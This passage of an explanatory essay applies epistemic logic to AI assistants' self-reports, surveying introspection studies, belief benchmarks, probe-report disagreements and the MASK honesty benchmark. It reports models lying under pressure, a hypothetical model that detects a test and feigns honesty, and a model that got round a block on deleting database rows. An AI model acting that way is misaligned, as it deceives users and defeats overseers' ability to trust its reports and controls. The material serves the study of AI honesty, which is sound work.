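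Their controls also show how easily an injection can produce false reports. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At a layer where this bias towards answering "yes" was low, it still said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It detected injections at that layer more often than it answered "yes" to any control question, so the bias does not explain the whole effect.

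To an interpreter, such a model resembles the assistant that says, "I have a view about the ferry, but I don't know what it is." KD45 rules that assistant out. The experiment therefore gives a reason not to assume axioms 4 and 5 when interpreting self-reports, though it does not refute KD45 for beliefs, because an injected concept is not a belief.

A model may also report its own state as a fact about the world. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes injecting concepts into models that process both images and text. The models often reported the injected concept as something visible in the image. Replacing the image's internal states with those of a plain grey image restored correct reports, provided the replacement came early enough in the network. A route planner with a traffic camera could similarly report a closed barrier that appears only in its activations. The interpreter could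 correctly enter Said_s "the barrier is closed" but should not take the report as evidence about the barrier.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes a related objection, that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a manipulation of their input. They may be reacting to an anomaly without representing it as a state of their own.

The absence of a report is weak evidence too. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain state" that changed a model's behaviour. They could decode the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. But without that training, the model reported the state no more often than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. An interpreter should not write ¬B_s p merely because the assistant never said that it believed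 p.

*Don't Ask* (2026) reports that asking a model to rate its own state on a numerical scale shifts the state the rating is meant to measure. If an interpreter asks the assistant how confident it is in the bridge, from 0 to 10, a probe reading taken afterwards may differ from one taken before.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

A self-report can be accurate without depending on anything specific to the model that gives it. Suppose two assistants, A and B, differ only in the random numbers that set their initial weights. If A's answers about itself predict B's internal states just as well as they predict A's own, they carry information about assistants of that kind but do not show that A has special access to its own states.

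Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) applied this test to 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The prompted measure came from asking the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable. They correlated each model's prompted preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model.

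The main analysis covered the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed enough for introspection to be detectable. The correlation between a model's prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, and when similarity between models was controlled for, a model predicted itself no better than it predicted others. A second experiment, in which models chose the more likely next word, gave the same result, even for random sequences of words with no correct answer.

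The models generally answered the grammar questions accurately, so misunderstood instructions do not fully explain the result. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. Their test concerns knowledge of language, but it shows why an interpreter should compare the assistant's self-reports with the states of a nearly identical model as well as with the assistant's own states.

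*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports a similar failure for sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Comsa and Shanahan had described a model's correct estimate of its own temperature as a modest case of introspection. In the new tests, asking for a "crazy sentence" often led a model to report a high temperature even when the setting was low. Models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging that of other models.

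In one direct test of beliefs, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models evidence that contradicted a fact learned in training, and measured the strength of the two competing "beliefs" across the network's layers. After showing the models examples, they asked them to predict which of three groups each measurement fell into. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a check on this experiment using probes that read only layer 0, where the network has hardly begun to process the sentence. For the learned fact, Gemma 3-27B scored 0.48 and the better probe 0.57, while Llama 3-70B scored 0.46 and the better probe 0.50. A model could therefore have done as well by recognising which names appeared in the question, without any access to its beliefs.

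Other studies are more favourable. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and these models did so better than other models trained on the same facts. They had no such advantage in predicting when they would be sycophantic, and they struggled to predict properties of long answers. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in frontier models without special training, although success on one task did not readily carry over to others.

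Training may also make self-reports more reliable. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) fine-tuned an open model on a set of preferences and stopped training at different points, which produced some versions that described the same learned task faithfully and others that described it unfaithfully. It found several signs that accurate reports and the learned preferences share a cause in one part of the network.

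These results justify separate standards for an assistant's reports about the world and its reports about itself. "The bridge is open" can be good evidence for B_s p even if the assistant cannot introspect. "I have no view about the ferry" needs to be checked against the assistant's behaviour, such as whether it phones the ferry office before sending a lorry to the quay.

### Keeping the driver's beliefs apart from the facts

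An assistant that talks to drivers also has to distinguish "the bridge is open" from "the driver believes that the bridge is open". In 2024, Suzgun and colleagues released KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. Some of its questions have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is "yes" even if X is false, because the user has just said so. Models answered correctly 54.4 per cent of the time when the false belief was the user's own, and 80.7 per cent of the time when it was a third person's.

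The third-person problem has since shrunk. In the version published in 2025, models released before GPT-4o were 15.5 per cent less accurate on false third-person beliefs than on true ones, while newer models were only 1.6 per cent less accurate, according to Nature Asia (2025).

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, asked what causes the first-person errors. They tested 10 open-weight models on 500 true and 500 false claims, each with 18 expressions in place of "I believe". With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true claims than on false ones. The gap ranged from 50 points for "vaguely remember" to minus 14 for "seriously doubt", where the models did better on false claims.

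They attribute the errors to task confusion, in which the model checks whether X is true when asked whether the user believes it. When its reasoning checked the facts, the model answered correctly on 25.1 per cent of false claims, compared with 75.8 per cent when it did not. This correlation does not show that fact-checking causes the errors, so they also varied the instructions. The table gives accuracy on false claims, in per cent.

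| Expression | No added instruction | Model must check facts | Model must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| four verbs of belief, such as "think" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

One instruction recovers much of the missing accuracy, which is strong evidence that the models can often do the task. The result for "vaguely remember" is harder to interpret. Many philosophers hold that nobody can remember that the bridge was open if it was closed, so "no" may be a reasonable answer there. But being certain of something doesn't imply that it is true, and the gap for "am certain" was 49 points.

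The results for "seriously doubt" do not quite fit the diagnosis either. The models scored better on false claims, as if they were judging whether the doubt was justified. A model that only answered whether X was true would say "no" to false claims and score badly on them. Nguyen and Salim tested single exchanges from one benchmark and no closed frontier models, so current commercial assistants may behave differently.

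The "I" in KaBLE's questions is the user, so the results concern attributions such as B_s B_u p and are weak evidence of whether the assistant reports its own beliefs correctly. When the driver asks what she believes, the assistant should not answer by checking the facts. By transparency, though, that is how it should answer a question about its own beliefs. A model could fail every KaBLE question about a false belief and still report its own beliefs correctly. It could also pass by repeating the user's words, without any access to its own states.

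An interpreter can test the two abilities together. Suppose the assistant's bulletin lists the bridge as closed, and the driver says she believes it is open. The interpreter asks the assistant whether the driver believes the bridge is open, and then whether the assistant itself believes this. An assistant that checks the facts both times answers "no" twice, and one that repeats the driver's words answers "yes" twice. An assistant that accepts the bulletin and keeps the two beliefs separate answers "yes" and then "no".

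## When the report and the inside evidence disagree

The assistant tells a driver, "The bridge is open." At the same moment, a probe on its activations classifies "the bridge is open" as false. The interpreter's file now has two entries, Said_s "p" and Probe_s "¬p", where the new symbol Probe_s records only what the probe returned. The entries do not contradict each other, because neither is a claim about the bridge or the assistant's beliefs. But the interpreter still has to decide what the assistant believes, and the disagreement has at least five possible explanations.

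### Five diagnoses

| Diagnosis | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Said_s "p" ∧ B_s ¬p | It says that the bridge is open but believes that it is closed. |
| Guessing | Said_s "p" ∧ ¬B_s p ∧ ¬B_s ¬p | It says that the bridge is open but has no view. |
| Failed self-knowledge | Said_s "I believe that p" ∧ ¬B_s p | It says that it believes the bridge is open, but it does not. |
| Plain error | B_s p ∧ ¬p | It believes that the bridge is open, but the bridge is closed. |
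| Faulty probe | Probe_s "¬p" ∧ B_s p | It believes that the bridge is open, and the probe has misread it. |

Insincerity is not yet lying. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, checks formal definitions of lying against the conditions that most philosophers accept. The definition that does best, by Sakama and colleagues, adds an addressee and an intention. With I_s for "s intends that" and u for the driver, it becomes

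Said_s,u "p" ∧ B_s ¬p ∧ I_s B_u p

The definition does not require p to be false or the driver to be deceived, and it excludes honest mistakes. If the assistant believes that the bridge is closed and says "open" to mislead her, it has lied even if the bridge reopened a minute ago.

Guessing corresponds to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit and *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) calls bluffing. Heidenreich also reports a weaker notion from Barry O'Neill, "talking through one's hat", which requires only that the speaker not believe p (¬B_s p). An interpreter can use it after establishing that the assistant does not believe what it said, even without knowing whether it believes the opposite.

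The diagnosis of failed self-knowledge applies only if the assistant has spoken about its own beliefs. If it spoke sincerely, then on this diagnosis it believes that it believes p but does not believe p (B_s B_s p ∧ ¬B_s p). KD45 rules this out, so an interpreter who works in KD45 has rejected the diagnosis before looking at any evidence.

An assistant's error does not by itself explain why a probe disagrees with its report. If the assistant wrongly believes that the bridge is open, a probe that reads beliefs should label "the bridge is open" as true. But a probe trained on labelled statements may track correctness instead of belief. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, supervised probes separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.80 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Methods based on the model's output scored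 0.44 to 0.64, because the model confidently asserted the misconceptions. The two approaches did about equally well on most other question sets. So a probe can disagree with a sincere assistant when the assistant is mistaken and the probe is not reading its beliefs.

### Why a list of commitments is not enough

Suppose the interpreter kept only a list of the assistant's commitments, written in plain formulas. If the list records what the assistant has said, it contains p under each of the first four diagnoses, and also when the assistant is honest and right. If the list records what the assistant believes, it contains ¬p for an insincere assistant, just as it does for an honest one that tells drivers the bridge is closed.

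No other plain formula would help. Suppose the real world is w3, where the bridge is closed, and consider three possible belief states: {w1, w2}, {w3, w4} and the set of all four worlds. The truth of a plain formula depends only on w3, so it is the same in all three cases. Yet an assistant that says "the bridge is open" is mistaken in the first case, insincere in the second and guessing in the third. If it says "I believe that the bridge is open", its self-knowledge has failed in the second and third cases but not in the first. Adding a basic statement for "the assistant said that the bridge is open" would not distinguish the cases, because it would be true in all three.

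### A calculation with invented numbers

The interpreter can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each belief given both the report and the reading. The inputs in this table are invented for illustration.

| What the assistant believes | Prior probability | Chance that it says "p" | Chance that the probe reads "false" | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.0475 | 0.29 |
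| ¬p | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.0765 | 0.47 |
| no view | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.0400 | 0.24 |

The prior is the probability before considering either piece of evidence. The products add up to 0.164, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior. Insincerity is the most probable diagnosis, but its posterior probability is slightly below one half. The 0.29 in the first row covers every case in which the probe has misread the assistant, whether or not the bridge is open.

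Now suppose an assistant that believes ¬p says "p" 5 per cent of the time instead of 30. The posteriors become 0.47 for p, 0.13 for ¬p and 0.40 for no view. Insincerity goes from the most probable diagnosis to the least probable, although the report and the probe reading have not changed. An interpreter therefore needs to estimate how often the assistant contradicts its own beliefs.

The calculation multiplies the two chances in each row. This assumes that the report and the reading are independent once we fix what the assistant believes, so that hearing the report would not help anyone predict the reading. Several things can break the assumption:

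- The probe may pick up the words that the assistant is about to produce. A reading of "false" then becomes rarer whenever it says "open".
- The prompt may affect both. If the driver asks for a story in which the bridge is open, the assistant will say "open" while its activations mark the sentence as fiction.
- The assistant may have misparsed the question, for example by missing a "not", and this could distort the report and the reading together.

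This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If we drop it but keep every number in the table, an assistant that believes ¬p could produce this combination of report and reading in anywhere from 15 to 30 per cent of cases. The other two rows have similar ranges, so the posterior for ¬p can lie anywhere between 0.26 and 0.78. To narrow that range, the interpreter would have to count how often the report and the reading occur together in cases where the assistant's belief is already clear.

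Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied real disagreements between what language models answer and what probes read. They found three kinds, which they call confabulation, deception and heterogeneity, whereas some researchers had concluded from such disagreements that models lie. In many cases the probes did better because their scores were better calibrated on uncertain questions, not because they gave more answers that were both confident and correct. This is a reason to give "no view" a higher prior in the calculation, at least for models of that generation.

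### Comparing statements under pressure with neutral answers

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents the most widely used measurement of insincerity in language models. It compares what a model states under pressure with what it answers without pressure, and does not use a probe. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. The benchmark comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI and has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public.

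Each example concerns a proposition whose truth is known. A test about the river might go like this:

1. A pressure prompt tells the assistant that it works for the bridge's owner, who is losing toll income, and a driver asks whether the bridge is open. The reply gives the statement, S.
2. In separate conversations, neutral prompts ask the same question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two related questions follow. If all the answers fit together, they give the belief, B. Otherwise the model counts as having no belief.
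3. A second language model translates the replies into values of the proposition, and a program compares them. If S and B differ, the model has lied. If B differs from the truth, it is inaccurate.

The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time. The table gives percentages for four of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

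| Model | Lied | Honest | Evasive or no belief | Lies as a share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 22.8 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 21.8 | 33.7 | 67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 47.6 | 25.8 | 36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 13.9 | 73.0 | 49 |

The benchmark's main honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of lies. The tiny Llama model scored 86.9, the highest of any model tested, although it was explicitly honest in only 13.9 per cent of cases. It mostly evaded the question or had no stable belief to contradict. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the public leaderboard, carries a warning that the score rises for models whose beliefs are unclear. A model that guesses under pressure therefore improves its score, because MASK counts a statement as a lie only if it has identified a contrary belief.

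This also affects the best-known finding, that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but less honest. The rank correlation between computing power and honesty was −0.60. It weakened when Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, and disappeared under a stricter version of the score, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. The results are good evidence that scale alone did not make models more honest, but weaker evidence that it made them less honest.

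### Results on newer models

By 2026, honesty scores varied more between models. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports full runs on seven newer models. Most were about as honest as the old trend predicts or less so, but two were much more honest and also among the most accurate. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of about 45 per cent for the model it covers and 88.3 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

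Anthropic's models are near the top. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's published tests, gives 95.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that model lies slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 but less often than the other models compared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lied in 33.4 per cent of cases in the original study, so the change from 30 to 5 per cent in the invented calculation is about as large as the real change between that model and Mythos Preview. But an interpreter should not simply copy these figures into the calculation, because they come from prompts designed to make models lie, and most drivers who want to cross the river are not trying to do that.

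The scores also depend on what counts as a lie. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses MASK-Rectified, a version that does not count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. On this version, Grok 4.5 was dishonest in 0.67 per cent of cases and Grok 4.6 in 1.90 per cent. In 2025 the company had reported a rate of 71.9 per cent for Grok Code Fast 1, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Both the models and the grading rule changed, so these figures don't show how much more honest the models became. The definition of lying by Sakama and colleagues gives some support to xAI's rule, since a speaker who is only acting does not intend anyone to believe the words. But MASK's examples include requests for disinformation that other people might read without knowing that a model wrote it in character. Ren and colleagues built the intention to mislead into the scenarios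 and did not test for it in each response.

A high score may also be weak evidence of how a model behaves in longer tasks. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a social deception game. It found no statistically significant relationship, which is unsurprising with so few models.

### Do neutral answers reveal belief?

MASK treats a stable answer to a neutral question as the model's belief. In the notation used here, it infers B_s ¬p from Said_s "¬p", provided that the assistant said it consistently and without pressure. Two findings give this inference some support. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, as one would expect if they hold more settled beliefs. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied in its earlier statements. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict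 in 83.6 per cent of the cases where it had given a definite answer.

The follow-up is weaker support than it looks. GPT-4o could have answered by rereading its statement and checking whether it was true, without access to what it believed at the time. The neutral answers and the confession would then agree because both came from the same factual knowledge, even if the model had not knowingly lied.

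More seriously, MASK can detect only lies that depend on the pressure. Suppose the assistant believes that the bridge is closed but tells everyone that it is open, including a researcher who asks neutrally. Its statement then matches the belief MASK attributes to it, so MASK counts it as honest. *smarter models lie less* argues that more capable models do better on the benchmark, but concedes that a sufficiently smart model might recognise a fictional scenario and pretend to be honest.

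The consistency checks can also miss a real belief. An assistant may believe that the bridge is closed but answer a related question wrongly because it has not drawn the consequence. MASK would then record "no belief", so its definition of belief requires some closure under consequence. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that one implementation of the benchmark made this check stricter than the original, and credits a user of that implementation with noticing the difference.

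Of the 1,000 public examples, 274 have no neutral question. The prompt supplies the fact, and MASK assumes that the model believes it. That assumption is usually reasonable, but a route planner could read "the bridge is closed" in its instructions and still trust a later bulletin that says otherwise.

Evidence from inside the network can reveal some of what neutral questions miss. Anthropic used a tool that translates Opus 5's activations into short English descriptions. When the model invented facts, the descriptions sometimes described the content as fabricated. This resembles the assistant whose probe reads "false" as it says "open". However, a speaker who makes something up may have no view on it, so the finding supports ¬B_s p more firmly than B_s ¬p. In another case, just before the model got round a block on deleting database rows, the descriptions suggested that it believed the user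 had approved, though nobody had. If the descriptions are right, the model was simply mistaken. Anthropic took these cases mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common such gaps are.

### Separating the diagnoses

Three further observations are enough to separate every pair of diagnoses, at least in straightforward cases. The interpreter should:

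1. Look at how the assistant routes lorries when it has nobody to mislead.
2. Ask again in several new conversations, with no reason to mislead and with "I don't know" as an acceptable answer. If the original report was about the assistant's own belief, repeat that question.
3. Send someone to look at the bridge.

| Diagnosis | Routes | Answers | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | avoid the bridge | "closed" | open or closed |
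| Guessing | wait until it has checked | "I don't know", or answers that vary | open or closed |
| Failed self-knowledge | avoid the bridge or wait | "I believe that it is open", every time | open or closed |
| Plain error | use the bridge | "open" | closed |
| Faulty probe alone | use the bridge | "open" | open |

Routes reveal beliefs only if the interpreter knows what the assistant is trying to achieve. An assistant that suspects a test might also send a lorry to the closed bridge to keep up the pretence that it is open. In that case, the interpreter can intervene on the assistant's activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that pushing a Llama model's activations towards honesty raised its MASK score from 53.6 to as much as 81.2 per cent. If the same push changes the assistant's answer from "open" to "closed", insincerity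 becomes a more likely explanation than a faulty probe. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence against insincerity, because steering did not remove all the lies in the experiment.

If the assistant uses the bridge and it turns out to be closed, the assistant was wrong about the bridge, and the probe misread what the assistant believed. The interpreter should test the probe on other statements that the assistant confidently gets wrong. If the readings match the facts rather than the assistant's answers, the probe measures whether statements are correct, and the interpreter should not record its readings in the file as beliefs.
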